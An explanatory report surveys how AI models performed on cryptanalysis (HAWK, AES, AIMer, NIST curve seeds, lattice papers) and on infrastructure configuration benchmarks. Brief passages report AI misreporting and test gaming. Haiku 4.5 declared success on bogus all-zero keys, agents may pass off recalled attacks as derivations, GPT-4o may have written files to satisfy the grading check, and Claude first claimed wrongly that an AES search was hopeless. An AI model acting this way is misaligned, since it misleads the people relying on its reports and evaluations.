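SpoC encrypts messages and protects them against tampering. Its 128-bit version skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, and an attacker who sees the results of two chosen queries can recover the secret key. Earlier published attacks worked only on weakened versions or needed far more data. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found the same attack in separate runs. Both are Anthropic models and may share training data, so their findings are not fully independent, but running the attack script does recover the key.

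KINDI lets two parties agree on a shared secret. Similar schemes usually repeat the encryption during decryption to catch altered ciphertexts, but KINDI's designers left this step out to save time and published a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof relies on the claim that only one ciphertext can produce a given shared secret. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can produce the same secret as the original, and used this to recover the private key. To the knowledge of Fluri and colleagues, nobody had published either flaw before.

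More of the wins on the weakened versions came from real cryptanalysis. At the easy level, Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes through cryptanalysis, and the other models broke between 13 and 21. At the hard level, Mythos 5 broke about eight and the others about one each. On Tier 1, about 78% of each model's wins exploited weaknesses in the design, and the rest exploited bugs.

### A test of recall

Nearly all the Tier 1 attacks are old and public, so a model may have recalled an attack rather than derived it. The prompt told agents not to recall known solutions, which makes it harder to judge which happened. On one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles. An agent following this instruction might present a recalled attack as its own derivation.

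AIMer, a signature scheme that won a South Korean competition, offers a better test. A new attack on its central component appeared in May 2026, and no tested model has a disclosed training cutoff later than January 2026. The attack applies when someone misuses the scheme by combining one secret with many public values, called initialisation vectors (IVs). Each IV gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the task is harder with fewer IVs. Fluri and colleagues tested six models, including the older Claude Opus 4.7.

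| IVs allowed | Models that recovered the secret |
|---|---|
| About 256 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 150 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 25 | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 |
| 15 | None |
| 11 | None |

All the successful models used a standard technique called linearisation, which replaces each product of unknowns with a new unknown. This makes the equations simple to solve, but the attacker needs many more of them. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 also combined equations in pairs so that the secret cancelled out, which reduced the number of IVs needed to about 24. The published paper doesn't use this trick. Its main contribution is a more sophisticated method that works with as few as 11 IVs, and no model rediscovered it.

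The result suggests that the models relied more on reasoning than on recall, though the reasoning was modest. They adapted a known technique to a problem whose published solution they had probably never seen, but they didn't invent the new method that the hardest cases needed. Older work on AIMer's predecessor was probably in their training data, since Opus 4.7 quoted the computational complexity of earlier attacks from memory. These remembered figures led it to give up on an approach that worked for Opus 4.8.

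Individual results in the table are also noisy. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 failed with 256 IVs, although they could have ignored the extra ones and used the attack that worked with 25. The failures with 11 IVs are weak evidence too, because the published method takes about 33 hours with that many. The failures with 15 IVs are more informative, because the method then takes about an hour.

### Scores from different years

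No model took both AICrypto and CryptanalysisBench, so the difference between their best scores (56% on AICrypto's contest challenges and 86% on Tier 1 of CryptanalysisBench) should not be read as a year of progress. AICrypto's contest challenges have planted weaknesses and allow three attempts of up to 100 actions each, while CryptanalysisBench uses real schemes and allows two runs of two hours. CryptanalysisBench also has no human baseline to compare with AICrypto's. Easier tasks alone could account for either score being higher.

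Fluri and colleagues provide a better comparison by running several Claude models on the same 49 Tier 1 schemes. Haiku 4.5 broke none and Sonnet 4.5 broke 9. Opus 4.6 broke 30, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 broke 34 each, and the newer models in the main test broke between 36 and 42. Most of the improvement came between the 4.5 and 4.6 generations. Sonnet 4.5 often named the right attack but couldn't program it. Haiku 4.5 commonly submitted something that was not an attack, such as an all-zero key, and then declared success.

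By July 2025, the language models that Wang and colleagues tested could already solve up to 56% of the contest challenges, including attacks on misused RSA, though the challenges contained weaknesses planted for solvers to find. Anthropic's July 2026 statement that language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier is therefore too strong.

AICrypto seems to have no published scores for the models of 2026. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a score of 96.3% for GPT-5.5 on a set of professional contest challenges chosen by OpenAI, but the set isn't limited to cryptography and the model gets 12 attempts per challenge. A model with a one-in-four chance per attempt would solve about 58% of challenges within three attempts and 97% within 12. Extra attempts would help less than that in practice because real challenges vary in difficulty. GPT-5.5 is probably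 much better than the models of 2025, but the two percentages alone don't show by how much.

On 20 November 2026, MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported running an unreleased model on Tier 2 of CryptanalysisBench with the original setup. The company lists individual breaks but gives no overall score, so the model can't be ranked against the five models from July. The breaks still change which schemes appear sound. In July, the models beat the full-strength hash function Blender and the encryption scheme LOCKER only by exploiting bugs in the sample code. MiniMax's model found two inputs with the same Blender hash in at most 2.3 seconds without relying on those bugs. It also repaired the LOCKER code, then recovered the shared secret in two seconds by solving the mathematical problem meant to protect it.

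## Case reports from cryptographic research

CryptanalysisBench counts failures as well as successes. A company that announces a new attack usually doesn't say how many other schemes its models failed to break, so the announcement shows what is possible but gives no success rate. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers formed in November 2026, urges AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort each took.

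*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) comes a little closer to counting both successes and failures. An AI workflow with human review at the end found faults in eight published constructions and no attack on three other targets. Eight out of eleven is still not a success rate, because the paper may omit targets that produced nothing of interest.

### HAWK from May to July 2026

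HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. According to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), NIST selected HAWK on 14 May 2026 for the third round of its search for new signature standards, citing the scheme's strong performance and simple integer arithmetic. NIST also encouraged further analysis of the scheme's security assumptions.

On 25 June, four researchers (Nelson, Limbrey, Ling and Mendelsohn) published an attack on HAWK that they expected to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key size. Such an attack would have made HAWK insecure. But their argument rested on four unproven assumptions about number theory, and they wrote that they did not claim to have broken HAWK because they had not yet tested those assumptions.

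Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, tried to implement the attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. The attack repeats a random procedure until it succeeds. Each pass is fast, so the total running time is polynomial only if the number of passes is. One of the four assumptions implied that the chance of passing a key step would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n measures the size of the scheme. An attempt passes this step only if a mathematical object called an ideal is of the simplest type. The class number is the number of types, so a larger class number suggests a smaller chance of passing. Saarinen measured the class number and the chance of passing on toy versions of the scheme.

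| n | Attempts | Successes | Average class number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,467 | 17 (0.69%) | 242 |
| 16 | 51 | 0 | 87,330 |

The zero in the second row is weak evidence, because even at the success rate for n = 8, 51 attempts would produce no successes about 70% of the time. The class number is better evidence, since it grew about 360-fold when n doubled. Two sizes can't show that this growth is faster than every polynomial, so Saarinen also relied on an unproven theoretical estimate that it is. Ling, one of the four researchers, later accepted that the assumption was invalid.

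Saarinen published this analysis on 5 July. On 28 July, Anthropic announced a different attack, which Claude Mythos Preview had found, developed and verified in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. Anthropic had already sent it to HAWK's designers in June, before Saarinen's refutation was public.

The attack uses a hidden symmetry of the lattice behind HAWK, a transformation that maps the lattice onto itself as a quarter turn does a square grid. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry could attack HAWK, but nobody knew whether this was possible. Claude found a way to do it by searching for the shortest vector in another lattice with only n/2 + 1 dimensions. That search still takes exponential time, but far less than before. For HAWK-256, a small test version, the estimated number of operations needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to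 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and Anthropic released demonstration code. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Aumasson puts the security of HAWK-512 at no more than 108 bits, and possibly as low as 81, against a target of 128.

HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but removed much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals.

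Saarinen notes that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients. Ling's group had also published a related way to halve the dimension of a lattice problem at EUROCRYPT 2026. Ling nevertheless wrote to NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". The statement fairly describes the race to attack HAWK, in which Ling had taken part, but a result on one scheme isn't enough to support a claim about cryptanalysis in general.

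### What the people contributed

The Anthropic researcher who supervised the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The researcher's guidance was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Several Claude agents did the mathematical work, exchanging messages as they went. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, and they found the attack only because another agent kept working on that idea.

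Human persistence mattered more in Anthropic's other July result, on AES. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to estimate its safety margin. When an Anthropic researcher first asked for a better attack, Claude replied that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher told it that models tend to give up too early, and Claude rewrote its own harness to look for new ideas. The researcher then suggested attacking the seven-round version and sent three more substantive prompts over the next day or so, asking for new attacks, refusing Claude's proposal to switch to another cipher, and asking again for hard findings.

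None of these prompts contained a cryptographic idea. The researcher chose the target, decided what would count as a worthwhile result, and kept paying for computation after the model's first answer, which was that the search was hopeless. That answer was fluent but wrong, and a less persistent user would probably have believed it. Anthropic doesn't report a comparison run without the encouragement, so the effect of the encouragement is uncertain.

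Claude's main idea removes one of the guesses the attacker has to make. Suppose an attacker sees the sequence 112, 147, 130 and knows that it matches an entry in a large table, except that someone has added the same unknown number from 0 to 255 to each term. The attacker could subtract each of the 256 possible numbers and look up each result. Indexing the table by the differences between neighbouring terms is quicker. These differences are 35 and −17 whatever the unknown number is, so they serve as a fingerprint that the attacker can find with one lookup. Claude found a more complicated fingerprint that removes the need to guess among 256 possibilities in the best earlier attack of this type. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further speedups the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before.

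The AES attack can't be run in practice, because the attacker would need the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years to collect at a billion per second. Researchers therefore have to check the argument on paper. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the attack, which Claude had conceived in a week. This makes the AES result less certain than the HAWK attack, which anyone can test by running it.

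Saarinen objects that AI companies make research sound like it takes a single prompt, and writes that "you can't reliably 'one-shot' anything very advanced". In Saarinen's own work, the human asks for code, then tests, then corrections, and has models from different companies check each other. The AES case doesn't contradict this, because although the researcher wrote few prompts, Claude produced about a billion tokens of proposals, experiments and criticism, so most of the trial and error happened inside the harness.

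Saarinen's approach also produced an attack of its own, on versions of McEliece, an encryption scheme that uses error-correcting codes. It recovered the secret key of a public challenge named TII-252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The hardest challenge anyone had solved by the contest's deadline in May 2024 was TII-83. The numbers in these names exaggerate the advance, since they measure only the work needed for a crude brute-force search. Despite its lower number, TII-129 took four and a half hours on a server with the same method. The attack works on particular weak settings, and Saarinen doesn't claim that it threatens the standardised version of McEliece.

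### The seeds of the NIST curves

In October 2026, Claude solved a historical puzzle about the origins of the curves used in ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme whose security depends on a mathematical object called an elliptic curve. NIST published a set of recommended curves in 2000, each derived from a 20-byte number called a seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, and some people suspected that it had picked them to produce curves it could break. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the favoured story, which was that an NSA employee had made the seeds by hashing a joke about getting a pay rise.

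*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked an internal research version of Claude where the seeds came from, without mentioning the theory that they came from a joke. In less than half an hour, Claude found that they came from `drand48`, a standard random-number function, started from the computer's clock. Leaving out the joke may have helped, because human searchers had spent years on that theory.

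As an independent check, described in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote a program that starts the function from a given time, draws 20 bytes at a time, and rejects every seed that yields an unsuitable curve. When the program starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, its 1,842nd candidate is the seed of P-256, one of the published curves. A 20-byte seed has 2^160 possible values, so the match can't be luck. The procedure accepts about twice as many seeds as NIST published, which remains unexplained.

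The answer rules out one kind of backdoor. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how the NSA could have searched for a weak curve if it had about 2^70 seeds to choose from. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, so even if the NSA could have picked any second and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it would have had only about 2^30 choices.

This puzzle was difficult for people but hardly unfamiliar to a language model, since `drand48` and clock-based seeds are part of ordinary programming. A short program can also test any guess.

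### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography that it had produced with unreleased Claude models. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours had circulated for two weeks beforehand, including false claims that RSA had been broken. One paper describes a quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, whose regular algebra makes encryption faster. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards meant to resist quantum computers, use structured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

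The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a structure of size n, the number of operations grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, which is far slower growth than 2^n. Both standards use n = 256. With logarithms to base 2, n to the power log n is 256^8, or 2^64, but a multiple of 16 in the exponent would raise that to 2^1024. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible.

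The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping n at 256, so the algorithm's advantage at large n doesn't apply to them directly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises users of the standards to do nothing for now. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer operations. It also expects the attack to improve soon and advises choosing the highest security level each application can support. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the group has 21 members and that Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication.

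Outsiders can't yet assess the latest reports in the same way. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that tests of unreleased models had found weaknesses in internet cryptography that pose no immediate threat (Chowdhary, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic*). The companies have not named the algorithms, given the cost of an attack or said whether it needs a quantum computer, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Both intend to switch their own systems to post-quantum schemes by mid-2027, which suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key schemes.

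### Errors in human proofs

AI models have also found mistakes in cryptographers' work. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted a preprint that seemed to solve the major open problem of using a standard lattice assumption to build very short proofs that a computation is correct. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini found a flaw in the preprint. The prompt told the model to review the paper, criticise its own review and repeat both steps. Within days of announcing the result, Guan and Yogev reported that they could not fix the flaw, and they later removed the main claim.

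The flaw was a small mismatch between a definition and a construction. The security proof required a property to hold for every value of a random parameter, but the construction guaranteed it only for nearly every value. Rare exceptions hardly matter when the value is chosen at random, but an attacker who can try many values can search for an exception and exploit it.

Gemini also raised less relevant issues, and Mohnblatt points out that Google's account leaves unclear whether any of Gemini's objections were false. The same omission weakens Aumasson's report that models found errors in most of the EUROCRYPT 2026 proofs he gave them. A reviewer that objected to every proof would also catch every faulty one, so readers need the number of false alarms to judge how useful these checks are.

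### Withdrawn and refuted claims

There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI company withdrawing a claimed cryptographic attack. This is weak evidence of reliability, since companies choose what to announce and may never disclose a failed claim.

The nearest case comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, and it withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is about 0.4%, counting only errors found in the first day. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, notes that the release included no cryptography. OpenAI's models may have had no results in the field, or the company may have withheld any it had. The December statements make withholding more plausible than it was in October.

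People publish wrong attacks too, so a polished but false argument is no sign that a model wrote it. In August, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presented an algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography far more thoroughly than Anthropic's. Saarinen found that two of its lemmas looked wrong, and three other researchers proved that the algorithm doesn't solve the problem. By 15 August, fprox had added a correction to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (2026), an article explaining the claim.

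### The dispute about symmetric ciphers

HAWK and the lattice standards are public-key schemes, which use one public key and one secret key. AES is a symmetric cipher, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Aumasson predicts that the established symmetric ciphers and hash functions will remain secure, mainly because they lack neat mathematical structure.

The hash function BLAKE3 is a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs (an XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ). The order of additions and XORs matters. Adding 1 to 3 and then XORing with 1 gives 5, but XORing first and then adding gives 3. After many rounds of these operations, no simple equation describes the result. Aumasson quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares cipher design to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. Green doubts that many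 more hours of raw intelligence will untangle the result.

Aumasson adds that almost every attack on such ciphers is a form of differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a change in the input affects the output. Researchers have explored this approach thoroughly, so he thinks a new class of attack is unlikely. Finding a useful pattern also takes experiments, which he expects will make the task harder for a language model.

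The point about experiments is the weakest, because agents can already run them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and finishes within hours. The model also improved attacks on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, another symmetric cipher. Both are large gains, but neither breaks the full cipher.

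Aumasson (2019) argued in *Too Much Crypto* that several standard designs use more rounds than they need. His prediction has held up well so far. In *6 years after too much crypto*, Aumasson (2025) reports that practical attacks on SHA-3 still reached no more than five of its 24 rounds. But this evidence predates the models of 2026, so it mostly shows how well the designs resisted attacks by people.

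Anthropic replies that capabilities may keep growing and that many ciphers in use have received less scrutiny than they deserve. This is compatible with a narrow reading of Aumasson, who speaks only of established schemes. MiniMax's collision in full-strength Blender, a little-studied hash function, fits both views. The two sides disagree about AES, SHA-3 and similar designs. AI has recently solved famous problems that experts had worked on for decades, so a design's long resistance to human effort is a weaker guarantee than it used to be. Aumasson answers that those problems had structure to exploit. No published attack on a full-strength established cipher seems to contradict him yet.

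### Is cryptography still unfamiliar?

Saarinen writes that the models were trained on every paper in the IACR's ePrint archive, the field's main preprint server, and on public code. Outsiders can't check this, but it is a reasonable guess. Anthropic's HAWK agents could also read the published literature while they worked. The notation and known facts of mainstream cryptography are no longer unfamiliar to a model with such access.

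The method can still be new, as in the HAWK attack, which combined known tools in a way that nobody had tried. In *OMEGA*'s terms, this is a compositional problem, and in 2025 a 7-billion-parameter model barely improved on such problems with training. In the AIMer test, the models of mid-2026 adapted a standard technique but did not find the new method that the hardest cases required. This limit may have moved as well, since a later, unreleased model produced the November algorithm, which Ryan calls a new line of attack.

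## Tests of systems configuration and operation

Configuration files set how existing software behaves, for example how much memory a program may use or which machines can reach a database. A mistake in one can be harder to notice than a failed attack on a cipher, because everything may still appear to work. Models write these files fluently because the formats are common, but many of the individual settings are rare. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *BYOS* that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has more than 18,000 options and a new version every two or three months.

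### A memory limit that never takes effect

Most Linux distributions use systemd to start background programs. It reads a short text file, called a unit, for each program. Suppose an administrator asks a model for a unit that limits a reporting program to 512 megabytes of memory, and the model writes this:

```
[Service]
ExecStart=/usr/local/bin/report
MemoryMaximum=512M
```

The real directive is `MemoryMax=`. According to its documentation, systemd responds to an unknown directive in a unit by logging a warning, skipping the line and loading the rest, so the program starts without a memory limit.

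| Command | What the administrator sees |
|---|---|
| `systemctl start report` | No output, as with any successful start |
| `systemctl status report` | "Active (running)", perhaps with the warning among recent log lines |
| `systemctl show -p MemoryMax report` | `MemoryMax=infinity` |
| `systemd-analyze verify report.service` | A warning that names the unknown directive |

The last two commands reveal the problem, but an administrator who trusts the file has no reason to run them. The mistake may go unnoticed for months, until the program uses up the machine's memory.

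A correct unit file can fail in the same way, because versions of systemd that predate `MemoryMax=` ignore that line. A model trained on recent documentation can therefore write a unit that works on one server and silently fails on another.

Settings also depend on each other. The kernel option ZSWAP, which compresses memory pages on their way to disk, requires the option SWAP. If a configuration file turns on ZSWAP but not SWAP, the kernel's build tools drop ZSWAP, and the kernel compiles and boots without it. By default, the tools also drop invented option names without a warning.

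### Terraform files that pass and are still wrong

Terraform creates cloud resources, such as servers and storage, from text files, a practice called infrastructure as code. Mistakes in a file take effect as soon as someone applies it. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of a storage bucket that is exposed because the file configured it that way.

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested three models on 186 requests for Amazon cloud infrastructure and put each generated file through three checks. `terraform validate` rejects bad syntax and unknown settings. `terraform plan` works out what Terraform would create and catches broken references between resources. An intent check then tests whether the planned resources match the request. A file that fails only the intent check contains a silent error, because Terraform reports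 no problem with it.

| Model | Passed `validate` | Also passed `plan` | Also passed the intent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 158 (84.9%) | 144 | 116 (62.4%) |
| GPT-4o | 110 (59.1%) | 95 | 77 (41.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42 (22.6%) | 35 | 26 (14.0%) |

GPT-5.4 wrote many more valid files than the older GPT-4o, but it also made more silent errors (28 compared with 18). These errors made up similar shares of the files that passed `terraform plan`, 19.4% for GPT-5.4 and 18.9% for GPT-4o, so a file that passed was no more likely to be right if it came from the newer model. The similar shares may hide some improvement, because GPT-5.4's files probably included harder tasks on which GPT-4o never reached the intent check.

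Jouini then gave GPT-4o more help, one step at a time. Each row of the next table includes the help from the rows above it.

| Help for GPT-4o | Failed `validate` | Failed `plan` | Failed the intent check | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 15 | 18 | 41.4% |
| Tools to look up documentation | 27 | 19 | 9 | 70.4% |
| Up to three retries with error messages | 8 | 7 | 14 | 84.4% |
| Text of the intent check | 1 | 9 | 3 | 93.0% |

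Documentation halved the silent errors and cut validation failures even more. Retries fixed most of the remaining visible errors, but silent errors rose from 9 to 14 because some files that Terraform had previously rejected now reached the intent check and failed it.

As with rare programming interfaces, retries don't always help, because an error message that an argument is "not expected here" doesn't supply the correct name. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small model, still failed 69 tasks after searching the documentation and retrying, and invented settings caused 27 of those failures. Some of the missing facts are arbitrary, such as the rule that passwords for a certain Amazon service must have 16 to 128 characters. GPT-5.4 added this rule when it studied the small model's mistakes and rewrote its instructions. The rewritten instructions raised the small model's score from 45.7% to 53.2% without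 retries.

The last row of the table is hard to interpret. Jouini takes it as evidence that most of the remaining silent errors came from requests that left out information the model needed. This is plausible, and the model hadn't really failed in those cases. But the text of the intent check is also the grading rule, so the model may have written files just to satisfy it.

Jouini tested GPT-5.4 only without documentation or retries. There seem to be no published scores on this version of the benchmark for late-2026 models.

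The tasks are a repaired selection from IaC-Eval, a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the problems. That score may understate GPT-4's ability. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues found in *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) that only 59% of the benchmark's own reference solutions passed `terraform plan`, though software updates since 2024 may have caused some of the failures. Jouini also found intent checks that rejected correct files.

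On 458 tasks from a repaired version, Nekrasov and colleagues raised the success rate from 27.1% to 62.6% by supplying structured information about Terraform's settings and their dependencies. Terraform then accepted 75.3% of the files, so about one accepted file in six still failed the intent check. That share is close to the one in Jouini's tests, though the two studies supplied knowledge differently.

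The gap can be much wider when a model has to edit existing code. In *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), 89% of the edits by Mistral Large had the right format and could go into the codebase, but only 14% were correct.

Deploying the files is a stricter test than running `terraform plan`. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) does this with CloudFormation, Amazon's alternative to Terraform, and returns the errors to the model for another attempt. According to *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026), this feedback made more files deployable, but the files matched users' requests and met security standards far less often than they deployed successfully.

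Terraform's checks don't cover security either, so *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) runs two security scanners on every file that passes `terraform validate`. *Compared to What?* points out that a count of scanner warnings means little without a human baseline. An average of eight warnings per resource could mean that the model writes insecure code, that it writes more infrastructure per file, or that the scanner flags almost everything.

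### Repairing Kubernetes files

Kubernetes runs programs in containers (isolated software packages) across many machines. *LLMSecConfig* (Ye, Le and Babar, 2025) collected 1,000 Kubernetes files from popular projects. The security scanner Checkov had found at least one problem in each file. A model received the scanner's report, the source code of the violated rules and the related documentation, and could retry up to five times.

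Mistral Large 2 produced a file that passed the scan in 94.3% of cases, compared with 40.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Almost all the files from both models were valid YAML, the format Kubernetes uses, so a syntax check would barely have distinguished the two models. GPT-4o-mini did worst on settings that control privileges, where fewer than half of its repairs passed.

Documentation had a mixed effect. Mistral Large 2 succeeded on 88.0% of files when given only the scanner's report. Adding the documentation lowered this to 65.2%, while adding the rules' source code instead raised it to 90.3%. Ye and colleagues suggest that the documentation added noise, but providing both gave the best result, 94.3%.

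A clean scan doesn't show that the program still works. Ye and colleagues describe the repairs as preserving the software's function, but they didn't measure whether the repaired files still ran properly. A repair that removed a permission the program needed would have counted as a success.

A scan can also miss when one setting overrides another. The setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` is meant to stop a program from gaining more privileges than the process that started it. According to Ye and colleagues, giving the container the powerful `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` privilege overrides this setting. But the scanner rule they print only checks that `allowPrivilegeEscalation` is set to `false`. A file with both settings would pass this rule, although a separate rule might flag the privilege.

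Network settings remained difficult even for Mistral Large 2. Ye and colleagues note that the difficult problem types tend to be rare in real files. This is consistent with data scarcity being the cause, but they didn't test that explanation. Both models date from 2024.

### Choosing settings for performance

A valid, secure setting can still make a program slow. In *Prompting for Performance*, Spieker, Matricon and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could choose good settings for widely used programs, including the video encoder x264, without running the programs. They tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o on three tasks, and added GPT-4.1 for the last two.

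One task was to list the x264 options that raise the bitrate most, where bitrate is the amount of data used per second of video. Over 20 attempts, the models mostly found the right top options but were unreliable about their order. For example, most ranked `preset` above `qp`, although measurements showed that `qp` had the larger effect. Below the top five, the lists varied a lot between attempts.

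In another task, the models ranked ready-made configurations for eight programs. The table gives the average position in which each model placed the best configuration, so 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | All programs, two configurations | All programs, five configurations | x264 only, five configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.46 | 2.75 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.46 | 3.09 | 4.24 |
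| GPT-4.1 | 1.47 | 3.01 | 4.04 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.50 | 3.19 | 4.27 |
| GPT-4o | 1.52 | 3.05 | 4.30 |
| Random choice | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The models did little better than chance on average across all the programs. On x264, however, four models did much worse than chance and DeepSeek-R1 did much better. The prompt asked for the highest bitrate, which makes files larger, while people usually want smaller files. The four models may have ranked the configurations as if the goal were smaller files, which would resemble the bias towards common answers that McCoy and colleagues found in tests with ciphers. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the five, seems to have avoided this.

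In the third task, the models wrote their own x264 commands for 30 videos, and these raised the bitrate far above the default. This can take little expertise, since a model only needs to know one or two options that turn quality up to the maximum. Adding x264's full help text to the prompt made no significant difference. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the models already knew the text, or that good settings depend on the hardware and the video in ways that no manual describes.

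Retries couldn't help with the ranking task, because a poor configuration runs without an error message. A user has to run both configurations and measure the results to find the better one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Tuning the Linux kernel

Lin and colleagues built BYOS to tune the kernel with a language model and a knowledge graph. The graph links goals such as faster file access to kernel options and their dependencies. They compared BYOS with GPT-5 alone and with AutoOS, an earlier tuning system that they reran with GPT-5.

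In ten runs each on the Linux distribution Ubuntu, BYOS produced eight kernels that compiled, booted and completed a speed test, and AutoOS produced five. This is weak evidence that BYOS is more reliable. If the two systems were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would arise about 35% of the time.

Kernels that worked were often slower than the default kernel, which scored 3,099 on the speed test. Four of the five working AutoOS kernels scored lower, one of them only 1,779, and so did three of the eight from BYOS. The runs may have had different tuning goals, which could explain some of the low scores. Otherwise, the low scores reflect errors that only a speed test would reveal.

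Lin and colleagues emphasise the best improvements from at least 30 runs. On Ubuntu, GPT-5 alone beat the default by 0.5%, AutoOS by 1.8% and BYOS by 7.1%. On openEuler, another Linux distribution, where the default was much slower, the gains were 35.5%, 113.8% and 155.4%. These numbers are relevant only to an engineer who can build and test dozens of kernels.

It is also unclear which part of BYOS helped. Lin and colleagues report testing GPT-5 without the part that links goals to options. Eleven of the twelve subscores from that run, and the total, are identical to those they list elsewhere for Qwen3-7B, a much smaller model, working alone. Two different models are unlikely to produce the same scores, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

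### Agents at the command line

An agent that can run commands can check its own configuration, for example by starting a server and connecting to it. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks in a Linux container and tests what they produced, so valid syntax is not enough to pass. Its overall score is only a rough guide to performance on configuration work. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench*, only 9 of the 89 tasks in version 2 were system administration, and the later versions also cover fields such as science and media.

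The benchmark has changed several times in 2026. The table compares one model, Claude Fable 5, with the highest score reported for each version.

| Version | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 89 | 83.8% | 91.4% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| 3.0 | 74 | 33.8% | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5) |
| 4.0 | 66 | 44.5% | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| 4.1 | 66 | Not listed | 71.2% (Copilot Fusion) |

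Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* and *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* list the highest scores for versions 2.1 and 4.0. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the other two.

Fable 5 scored 50 points lower on version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench because the tasks were harder. It scored almost 11 points higher on version 4.0, which had an eight-hour limit for every task, repaired versions of 19 tasks, and eight fewer tasks after removals. Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared to measure progress.

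Faulty tasks can also make models look weaker than they are. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed 28 tasks from version 2.0, including one whose instructions specified one database language while its tests required another. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that these fixes alone raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, by 12.1 points.

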